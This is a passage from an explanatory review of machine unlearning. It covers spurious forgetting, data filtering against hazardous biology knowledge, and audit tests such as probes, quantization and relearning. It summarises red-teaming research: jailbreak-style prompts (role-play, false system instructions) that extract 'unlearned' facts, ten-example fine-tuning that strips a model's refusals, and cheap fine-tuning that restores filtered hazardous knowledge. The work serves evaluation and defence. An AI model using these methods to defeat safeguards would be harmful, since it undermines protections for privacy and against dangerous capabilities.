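| Image classifier (ImageNet) | Photos repeated 10 times | About 65% of its "was in training" guesses were right after 10 epochs |
| Speech recognizer | Invented phrases repeated 20 times | Phrases about 330 times harder to guess after 10,000 steps, and close to the level of unused phrases after 50,000 |
| Small language model | Random strings repeated up to 100 times | No better than guessing after at most 10,000 steps |

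The language model result is less impressive than it looks because the attack was only slightly better than guessing to begin with. Repetition slowed the fading. An ImageNet photo inserted ten times was easier to detect after 20,000 steps than a photo inserted once was after 200. Photos that were hard to classify also faded more slowly. So did photos inserted just before a scheduled cut in the learning rate, because the smaller steps that followed did less to overwrite them.

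Jagielski and colleagues attribute the fading to randomness in the order of the data. They prove this for a simple task, estimating the mean of a normal distribution by gradient descent. Two runs start from the same point but use different first examples, $v$ and $-v$. After $k$ steps on randomly drawn data, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two distributions of models, a measure of how easily someone could tell them apart, is at most

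$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. Doubling the number of later steps halves the bound. The bound is larger for an unusual first example, which fits the slower fading of hard photos.

An attacker who knows the random choices can undo this protection. In one test, the attacker knew the whole training set and the exact batch order, so it could repeat the training with and without an example and compare the results. This attack was still 97% accurate dozens of epochs later. Some influence never fades. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a k-means problem in which one outlier determines which two groups of points the algorithm merges into a single cluster, and adding more data doesn't reverse this.

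An operator can't rely on gradual forgetting to satisfy a deletion request, because the experiments show only that particular attacks fail, whereas unlearning, as Jagielski and colleagues describe it, requires every possible attack to fail. Their definition of forgetting also treats an example the model never memorized as immediately forgotten, so it doesn't distinguish losing what was learned from never learning it.

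### Forgetting that is only apparent

A model that gets every old question wrong may still retain the answers. French describes early experiments in which networks that seemed to have completely forgotten old material relearned it very quickly, though later work found this wasn't always the case.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language models. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten examples that taught it to be an absolutely obedient assistant, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the share back to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model everything its original safety training covered.

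Zheng and colleagues then ran a more controlled test with invented biographies. They taught a model facts about 100,000 people and how to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers briefly retrained copies of the model, saved at different points, on questions about half of the original people. Accuracy on questions about the other half returned to nearly 100% for the copy saved after 150 steps and to 96% for the one saved at the end of the new training. The retraining contained no facts about this other half, so the model must have kept those facts and lost only the ability to use them in its answers. Freezing the model's lowest layers during the new training raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

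A model can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on the old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then trained it on facts about new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with those in both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

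They explain this with a simple model in which each fact links a person to an answer. The internal representations of all the people share a common component of strength $\alpha$. At first, the errors on the new facts all push towards the same group of answers, so training moves the representation $h_a$ of every old fact in the same direction:

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

Here $\dot{h}_a$ is the rate of change and $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Suppose a correct answer from A has a logit of 8, a wrong answer from A has 6, and the strongest new answer has 5. If the shift adds 4 to the new answers, the strongest one rises to 9 and the model chooses it. But the model still ranks the correct answer from A above the wrong one, so the fact is hidden rather than erased.

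The recovery depends on normalization, which keeps the network's representations at a fixed size. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for the features that distinguish one fact from another. The model needs these features to get the new facts right, so further training shrinks the shift and the old answers reappear. Meanwhile, changes specific to individual facts build up and cause the slow decline that follows. When Palit and colleagues removed the common shift from a transformer trained on the biographies, the collapse disappeared.

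*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on sequences made without some of the grammar's rules quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the underlying representations deteriorated only after much longer training.

Some forgetting is harder to reverse. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared 14 pairs of language models before and after further training, and tried to restore their lost ability to predict ordinary web text by adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each token and adjusting the model's overall confidence. These corrections recovered at most 36% of the loss, and almost none in models trained further on mathematics. In a simulation, they also recovered 29% of the loss in a model damaged at random, so a partial recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was only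 hidden. However, the corrections adjust only the model's output, so the information could survive inside the network in a form they can't reach.

### When an engineer relies on forgetting

Suppose a customer asks a company to delete some records, and an engineer trains the model further on the remaining data to make it forget those records. Whether this counts as unlearning could depend on the mechanism, the intent or the result.

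The mechanism can't rule out the engineer's work as unlearning, even though it resembles ordinary forgetting. The program runs the same gradient descent as a routine update and never uses the forget set. But retraining from scratch, the standard for unlearning, doesn't use the forget set either, and Neel and colleagues' certified method consists of gradient descent on the retained data, followed by random noise.

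The argument for defining unlearning by intent is that an operator does it in response to a decision about particular data. Jagielski and colleagues make this distinction, calling unlearning "an intentional act" and noting that forgetting may happen without intervention. The objection is that two companies could run identical training and end up with identical weights, yet only the one that meant to remove the records would have unlearned them, even though the customer would be no better off with that company than with the other.

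A definition of unlearning based only on the result would include a routine update that happened to make a model forget records nobody had asked to remove. It would also include a model that had never trained on the records. The result is still what matters to the customer, and the comparison with a retrained model doesn't depend on anyone's purpose.

Intent and result are best judged separately. The engineer is attempting unlearning because the purpose is to remove the influence of chosen data, and a comparison with the retrained reference shows whether the attempt succeeded. This is also why a company can't claim credit for a routine update it would have made anyway, even if the model happens to forget the records.

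Further training on only the retained data will often fail to make a model forget the rest. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) tested several methods of making an image classifier forget aquarium fish while still recognizing other fish. Further training on the retained photos preserved accuracy on them but removed little of what the model had learned about aquarium fish. This fits the earlier proof in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*. Graves and colleagues, whose work Jagielski and colleagues discuss, also found that continued training on small datasets was too slow to replace unlearning.

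The engineer could also stop too early. If the model goes through the collapse that Palit and colleagues observed, it will give wrong answers about the deleted records while still retaining them, and the next round of training may bring the right answers back. If the engineer uses text generated by the model to protect its other abilities, some of that text might also repeat the records.

### Filtering data before pretraining

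A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can filter it out of the pretraining data. The model then trains only on the retain set, so it already meets the standard for unlearning the removed documents. It may still learn some of the same content from documents that the filter missed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with the kind of biological knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark. Their filter had two stages:

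1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage, which used more selectively chosen data.

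Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not decline overall.

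O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which fine-tunes a finished model so that unwanted text produces scrambled internal representations. Circuit breaking did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but its effect wore off quickly when they fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models still lacked the unwanted knowledge after the same fine-tuning. Accidental forgetting can therefore undo suppression and expose knowledge that a filtered model would never have learned.

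Filtering also held up better against deliberate attempts to teach the model the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such an attack would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting the data to be harder, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

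Filtered models could also use the missing information when the prompt included it. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but may not work for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

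### Filtered and unlearned models compared

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) directly compared filtering with unlearning, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out either whole documents or single tokens. Filtering by token lets the model learn from the rest of a page that mentions a disease only once.

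With medical tokens replaced by a placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

They also used RMU, which pushes a model's representations of the forget set towards a random point, to remove medical knowledge from a trained model. At first, this model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. But to catch up with the unfiltered model, it needed only two thirds as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as the model trained with document filtering, and a thirteenth as many as the model trained with token filtering.

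Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by combining filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered data, their program took one step that raised the loss on some of the medical documents the filter had removed. For models with about a billion parameters, they measured how much medical text it took to reach the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers:

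| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

Even the largest of these figures is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion pretraining tokens. The method doesn't fit neatly into either category. The model trains on some of the unwanted documents, so they aren't withheld, but the aim is to stop it from acquiring medical knowledge rather than to remove knowledge it already has.

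Maiwald and colleagues found filtering less durable in models trained on protein sequences than in those trained on text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Predictions for viral proteins got worse, while those for other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. On their main task, this recovery took a larger share of the pretraining budget as models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that the share shrank. It isn't clear how well either trend would hold for much larger models.

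Every kind of filtering depends on finding the unwanted data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the need for high-quality labels on huge datasets as filtering's main weakness. It proposes a way of training that steers the unwanted knowledge into chosen parameters, which the developer can then delete. What the model learns from unlabelled documents on the same topic tends to end up in those parameters too, so the method tolerates some labelling errors. Like SISA, it makes removal easier by preparing for it before training starts.

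### Data altered to prevent learning

Developers choose what to filter out of their training data. People who publish photos online may want to stop others from training on them, but they have no say in that choice. They can instead turn their data into *unlearnable examples* by altering it slightly so that models learn little of use from it.

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced a method that adds noise to photos. The noise is too faint for people to see and is chosen to make the loss on each photo as low as possible. A model learns from its errors, and once the noise lets it predict the right label with near certainty, the gradient is close to zero. The model learns to connect the noise with the label and learns little about the face or object in the photo, so it does badly on photos without the noise.

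The noise can cover a whole image or a small patch, and can differ for each photo or be the same for a whole class. *Unlearnable Examples* tested the idea on face recognition but acknowledged many practical obstacles to large-scale use. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists later attempts to protect text, music, medical images and graphs in similar ways. Other researchers have tried to defeat the protection, and *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) proposes turning protected data back into "learnable examples". An owner can't update photos that someone has already copied, so a method invented later may defeat their protection.

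For the developer, this is a failure to learn, since the photos were in training and the developer wanted the model to learn from them, but it is the result the owner wanted. The photos still influence the model because it has learned the link between noise and label. If the owner later asked the developer to delete the photos, the developer would have to remove that link, which might make the model better at recognizing clean photos.

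## Tests that separate removed, hidden and never-learned information

If a chatbot gives the wrong birthplace for the novelist Ada Quill, the cause could be unlearning, accidental forgetting, suppression, failure to learn or withheld data. A refusal doesn't identify the cause either, because a developer can train a model to refuse questions whether or not it has learned the answers. Even a right answer doesn't prove that the model learned the fact, since a model can sometimes guess a fact it never trained on.

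Researchers therefore use tests that go beyond asking a question once. If each test worked perfectly, it would give these results, where "reference" means a model retrained without the data:

| Test | Removed or never learned | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a retrained reference | No clear difference | A difference, if the comparison covers the right behaviour |
| Membership inference | Same result as for the reference | Often a different result |
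| Changed questions | Right answers no more often than from the reference | Right answers more often |
| Internal probes | Answer no easier to read than in the reference | Answer easier to read |
| Lower-precision weights | Answer doesn't return | Answer may return |
| Relearning | As slow as in the reference | Faster |

Removed and never-learned information share a column because successful unlearning produces a model like one that never had the data, so no test of the finished model alone can tell them apart. An auditor with a copy from before the removal can test whether that copy had learned Ada Quill's birthplace. Without such a copy, the auditor depends on training records, which a company could forge. A fact that the model stored but can't recall would give the same results as one that was deliberately hidden.

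### Comparison with a retrained reference

Write $f(M)$ for the result of a test on a model $M$, such as its accuracy on the forget set. If unlearned models $M_u$ and retrained models $M_r$ have the same probability distribution, then so do their test results:

$$f(M_u) \overset{d}{=} f(M_r) \quad \text{for every test } f$$

A clear difference on any one test therefore shows that unlearning was not exact, but matching results on many tests do not show that it was, because another test might still reveal a difference. TOFU's forget quality is a comparison of this kind, but it covers only the truth ratio on plainly worded questions.

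Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, extended the comparison to slightly altered versions of forgotten photos. An unlearned classifier and a retrained one could agree on the original photo, but the unlearned one recognized more of the altered versions. Hsu and colleagues call this *residual knowledge*. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten photos showed it under alterations too faint for people to notice. Further training against such altered photos reduced it.

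Two retrained models can also disagree about a borderline photo because their random seeds differ. The test therefore needs several retrained models, and the unlearned model has to recognize altered photos more often than they do. Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement is unavoidable for inputs with many dimensions, even when unlearning meets the (ε, δ) definition. However, they assume the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, so the proof doesn't apply to nearly identical models.

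### Membership inference

If unlearning worked, a membership inference attack should do no better on the forgotten examples than it would against a model retrained without them. The same holds for data withheld from training. The attack might still succeed on data that a model trained on but failed to learn, because training can slightly lower the loss on a text without teaching the model to answer questions about it.

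An attacker can detect hidden data when the model's loss on it is either too low or too high. An unusually low loss on a forgotten text suggests that the model trained on it. Methods such as gradient ascent can push the loss far above that of an ordinary unseen text, which is just as easy to notice. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used a privacy score that gets worse as it moves away from zero in either direction. When they removed two of TOFU's fictitious authors, SimNPO scored 4.28, NPO 29.43 and RMU −29.93. RMU's score rose to 15.19 when they removed 20 authors, so a single measurement isn't enough to judge a method.

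In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) propose PARS, a method that trains a model to resist probes of its internal state. The original model's membership score on TOFU was −1.8, four other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but the right target is the score of a model retrained without the forgotten texts, which they don't report. A score so far from all the others might itself reveal which texts were forgotten.

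### Changed questions

If a model lacks a fact, rewording the question should help it little. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another unlearning method, LLMU. They found that simply rewording a question, or placing five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold on material the methods were meant to remove.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much more demanding test. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to remove two of them, who account for 40 of the questions. They used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers. They also tried two methods that steer the model through its input without changing its weights. These two methods had a forget quality of only 0.266 and 0.405 for two authors, falling to 0.001 and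 0.006 for 20 authors, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the recovery test.

For that test, another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out the answers and revised the ones that failed. It used eight approaches, including role-play, appeals to authority, rewording and passages for the tested model to complete. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

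| Method | Forget quality | Average leak rate | Leak rate by approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% to 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50% to 85% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45% to 90% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70% to 95% |

Before unlearning, the leak rate was 87.5%, a figure Gupta and colleagues give for the "unprotected base model", presumably the one they had fine-tuned on all the authors. Unlearning therefore lowered the rate by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions drew out the least information under every method, while appeals to authority and false system instructions drew out the most on average.

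By contrast, plain questions in other languages rarely produced leaks. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages, discarded one poorly translated question and put the rest to all four models. Of the 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and 5% in Spanish, but zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

These figures don't show that translation is a weak way to recover information. There is no leak rate for the original model on the translated questions, and it might also have been low. The measure was also different, counting an answer as a leak if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. A correct answer in Japanese would share almost no words with an English reference. The attacker also couldn't revise a translated question that failed.

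### How far to trust the recovery rates

The 0.2 threshold is low, and a response can cross it without revealing anything. Gupta and colleagues had one person check ten responses without seeing the judge's scores, and that person agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. One of these, which scored 0.739, said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when in the training data they were a florist and a game developer. The third disagreement was a correct disclosure that scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

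Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the wrong answer about the parents scored higher than five of the six real disclosures in the sample. Across all 1,280 responses, the judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924), but a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. Ten responses chosen for variety are too few to estimate the judge's error rate. Revising failed prompts probably makes these errors more common, because each new attempt can produce another wrong answer that is scored as a leak.

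A more serious gap is that Gupta and colleagues never ran the same recovery test on a model that hadn't been trained on the two authors. They used such a model only to calculate forget quality. Two of their examples of recovered information are that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male and that he was born in Kuwait City, both of which anyone could guess from his name.

Let $A_o$ be the leak rate of the original model, $A_u$ that of the unlearned model and $A_r$ that of a retrained model. The share of the original excess that survives unlearning is

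$$\frac{A_u - A_r}{A_o - A_r}$$

For SimNPO, $A_u$ is 74.7% and $A_o$ is 87.5%. If a retrained model leaked 20% of the time by guessing, about 81% of the excess would have survived, compared with about 27% if it leaked 70% of the time. At 74.7%, the test would give no evidence of hidden information, and SimNPO's forget quality of 0.999 would not be misleading.

A retrained model could plausibly have a high rate. In the tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues described earlier, a retrained model's answers had an average word overlap of 0.379 with the forgotten answers. Those tests used a smaller model and a larger forget set, but they show how similar a model's answers can be to the reference answers even when it wasn't trained on them.

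Some of the recovered answers can't be guesses, however. After unlearning with AltPO, the model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award. After NPO, it reproduced a sentence of more than 20 words about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his writing. Leak scores for the same question and approach also varied by unlearning method, with correlations of only −0.022 to 0.290 between methods. If most leaks were easy guesses, the same questions should have leaked under every method, though an unreliable judge would also weaken the correlations.

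The experiment therefore shows that these methods hid at least some information, but not that they hid nearly all of it. It also covers only one small model and two authors. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers for Microsoft Research, describes a gap between appearing forgotten and resisting recovery. This is a more careful claim than saying the information is still there.

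Tests that ask the same question many times also need a control model that never trained on the TOFU data. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured leakage on TOFU after NPO at 18.6% for a single answer and 75.9% over 64 sampled answers, compared with 26.7% and 84.3% for the original model. The control model would also get some answers right in 64 attempts, particularly when a question has only a few plausible answers.

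### Internal probes

If an unlearning method only blocked the answer near the output, a probe of the network's internal state should still find it. But the probe has to train on examples, so it may learn the answer from them instead of finding it in the network.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, measured this effect by including a retrained reference. They removed a whole class from image classifiers, froze everything but the last layer, and trained a new last layer on all the photos, including those of the forgotten class. These are the results for forgetting one class:

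| Model | Accuracy on forgotten CIFAR-10 class | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 75.00% | 60.80% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 77.35% | 85.20% | 46.40% |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 0% | 92.49% | 79.00% | 58.00% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0% | 67.09% | 67.20% | 58.00% |

The retrained models had never seen the forgotten class, yet a probe could recognize it 77.35% of the time on CIFAR-10. Features learned from other photos, such as wheels or fur, are enough to tell many new classes apart once a probe is trained with labels. On CIFAR-10, the random-label method scores about 15 points higher than the retrained models, which suggests that it left information behind. On CIFAR-100, it scores lower than the retrained models, so its 79% is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Without the retrained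 models for comparison, both results would have looked like failures to forget.

Gao and colleagues also ran the unlearning methods on the last layer alone. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class was again zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.08%, compared with 92.85% when they changed the whole network. The earlier layers were unchanged, so they kept any information they had about the forgotten class, but tests of the output couldn't detect this.

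They explain the result with an idealized network in which all photos of class $k$ have the same final representation, $\mu_k$. The last layer has a list of weights for each class and picks the class whose weights point most nearly in the direction of the photo's representation. If the representations stay fixed, gradient ascent on class $k$ leads to

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k$$

with γ between 0 and 1. The weights for the forgotten class now point directly away from its photos, so the network never chooses that class, although the photos still form a tight group.

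Gao and colleagues' remedy ties each class's weights to its average representation, so unlearning has to change the representations too. One version lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.16%. They count this as better than retraining, but by the usual definition it goes too far, because the goal is to match the retrained model's 77.35%. Another version still recognized 80.70% of the forgotten class in its ordinary output.

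Reisizadeh and colleagues studied language models. A model turns its logits into probabilities in such a way that only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 8 and 6. If a fact changes the representation in a direction that raises every logit equally, it leaves no mark on the output. Let $S$ be the fact, $R$ the final representation, $C$ the preceding text and $Z$ the next token. Under their assumptions, the mutual information $I$, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, satisfies

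$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is how far the fact moves the representation in that direction, $N$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ varies, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. The term ε (not the ε of approximate unlearning) measures how unevenly the move changes the logits, and it depends only on the last layer. Because ε doesn't appear in the lower bound, the output can reveal nothing while the representation still contains the fact. This proves that a fact can be hidden this way, but it doesn't prove that any particular method does so.

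To test whether real unlearning methods remove information or only hide it, researchers trained a probe at each layer to write out full answers. They used 80% of the questions about the forgotten material for training and the rest for testing. In one example from MUSE News, the right answer was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced 2005. RMU had looked robust in earlier tests with simple linear probes, but these generative probes recovered a good deal of the forgotten information, so when a probe recovers nothing, it may just be too weak. The published comparisons don't include a model retrained without the forgotten material, so some of the probes' success may come from the questions they trained on.

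Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons in public models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the pair tested 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers instead of asking it for a letter. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first for most questions that the original model had answered correctly.

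General knowledge could explain part of that, but it is a weaker explanation for two further results. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. For CUT and a method called K-FADE, cancelling a shift in a single direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction could hardly hold the answers to so many unrelated questions, so the model must have stored them elsewhere.

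Unlearning can also leave traces unrelated to the content it targets. 新智元 reports that after gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, some neurons that respond to all text were 3 to 50 times as active as before. With a method called TAR, the increase could reach several hundred times. Other methods made cybersecurity text act like a trigger that disrupts the model's later computations. An auditor might be able to use such traces to detect that someone tried to remove information, even if the auditor can't recover it.

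### Lower-precision weights

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called *quantization*. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its range, so the program rounds it to the nearest one. This rounding can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose a weight was 0.52 before unlearning and 0.54 after it, and the available values are 0.1 apart. Both round to 0.5. If every weight rounded to the same value as before, the rounded unlearned model would be identical to the rounded original and would retain the same information.

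Rounding the weights cannot bring back information that they no longer hold or never held. It uses no examples, so it can't teach the model the answer, which is an advantage over relearning and trained probes. If rounding brings back an answer that a model retrained without the data doesn't give when rounded in the same way, the unlearned model almost certainly still held the information before rounding.

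A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a method could hide an answer with one large change that survives rounding, such as reversing the last layer's weights. Rounding is most likely to undo changes that a method keeps small to protect the model's other abilities. It also introduces its own errors, so a fair test must include the original model at the same precision.

### Relearning

A *relearning test* retrains the model briefly and measures how fast the information returns. According to *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, this should work because, if unlearning only suppressed an ability, the structure that supports it is still in place, and a little training can reconnect it to the output. A model that never had the ability would have to build that structure first.

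Retraining a model on the test answers would not show whether it had kept the information, because any model can learn those answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) therefore assumes that the retraining text gives no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024) followed the same principle in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They let an attacker fine-tune the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on others that can't be inferred from the first set.

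For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. If the original model answered 70% of four-option questions correctly, the unlearned model would score about 62% after the attack, compared with 25% for guessing. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post about the study, lists gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU and training on wrong answers among the methods tested.

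This test relies on carefully chosen facts instead of a comparison with a never-trained model. Such a model would get practice with the type of question but would not learn the missing facts. The 88% is therefore stronger evidence of hidden information than the leak rates from changed questions. Deeb and Roger also suggest that tests overstate how robust unlearning is when the model learned the information in a separate round of fine-tuning. TOFU's models learn about the invented authors this way, so information from pretraining may be harder to remove than TOFU results imply.

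Reisizadeh and colleagues show what happens when the retraining text overlaps with the test. They fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forgotten news articles, then measured how closely the models reproduced the forgotten articles:

| Model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |

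The original model scored 56.3. NPO's rise from 0.3 to 41.5 after retraining looks like a large recovery, and PARS resisted recovery better. But GradDiff and SimNPO ended well above the original model, so the retraining must have taught those models some of the text. Separating what they had retained from what they had just learned would require putting a model never trained on the text through the same retraining.

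Training an unlearned model on text with little connection to the forgotten subject can still raise its scores. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, and measured how much the models' answers overlapped with their answers from before unlearning. The overlap increased in every case. Closely related text raised it most, but even meaningless filler in imitation Latin could raise it slightly. The filler contains no facts to teach the model, but it might have repaired the model's ability to write normal sentences, which would raise the overlap even if the facts were gone.

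Doshi and Stickland report a larger effect, in which training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance on the removed material. Fluency alone could hardly explain that recovery.

Rathi and Radford judge that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning by an attacker. Their comparison of RMU with filtering, described earlier, came closest to including a never-trained model. The model treated with RMU recovered only modestly sooner than the one trained on filtered documents.

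### When not disclosing is enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that many users only need the information to stay out of the model's answers, not to be removed from the model. *ReLearn* (2025) gives the example of someone asking how fans can contact a certain person. A good answer would mention the usual electronic channels without giving the private e-mail address. *ReLearn* requires an answer to omit the private fact, address the question and be fluent. Word overlap is a poor measure of relevance and fluency, and a model's average confidence in its own words can be high even when it repeats itself endlessly.

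Shi Zenglin's team at Hefei University of Technology works towards a similar goal with models that process both images and text. 王 (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper article *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* that the team trains a model to answer "I don't know" to private questions, and blocks the parts of that training that conflict with what the model should retain. Shi concedes that such an answer may only mean the model has learned to refuse. The team cares more about whether someone can extract personal details by deliberately pressing the model, and found that such extraction became harder.

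One older method the team tested made a model repeat a single word, whether it was asked where a person lived or about the hair colour in a photo. Shi points out that a model this damaged would get an excellent score on a test that measured only how little private information it revealed.

Whether hiding information is enough depends on what an attacker can do. If a company runs the model on its own computers and lets people only ask questions, outsiders cannot probe its layers, round its weights or retrain it. The test that matters then is whether changing the questions brings the information out, and the results from Gupta and colleagues are worrying because their attacker only asked questions. Once the weights are public, every test here becomes a possible attack. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model face some of the same risk, because a customer who trains it on harmless, unrelated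 text could unintentionally bring the hidden information back.

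## Proving that removal took place

Tests of a finished model can't distinguish removed data from data the model never had, so someone who asks a company to delete a record may want evidence of what the company did. The company could offer the new model's parameters or its records of how it trained them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither proves the company removed the record.

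### The argument from forged batches

The argument starts from the averaging of gradients within a batch:

1. The parameters after a step depend on the batch only through its average gradient.
2. Two different batches can have the same average gradient, or nearly the same.
3. A batch without a given record can therefore lead to the same parameters as a batch with it.
4. If the developer finds such a replacement for every step that used the record, the result is a plausible history of training in which the record never appears and which ends at the original model.
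5. The parameters fit both histories, so they can't prove which one is true.

Suppose a model has a single weight and a batch contains two records with gradients of 2 and 4. The average gradient is 3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.3. Two other records, with gradients of 1 and 5, also average 3 and would lower the weight by the same amount. If the owner of the record with gradient 4 asks for its deletion, the developer can keep the weight unchanged and claim that the step used the second pair. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution *forging*.

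Forging training steps undermines one common way to judge approximate unlearning, which counts a model as successful if its parameters are close to those of some model that training on the retain set could produce. A developer who can forge the right steps meets that standard without changing the model.

The second premise isn't true of every dataset. In the two-weight model from earlier, only the deleted example changes the second weight, so no batch of retained examples could move it to 5. Anyone who knew the starting weights could tell that training had used the deleted example. But Thudi and colleagues only need forging to be possible in some cases, because evidence that sometimes fits a false history can't serve as general proof.

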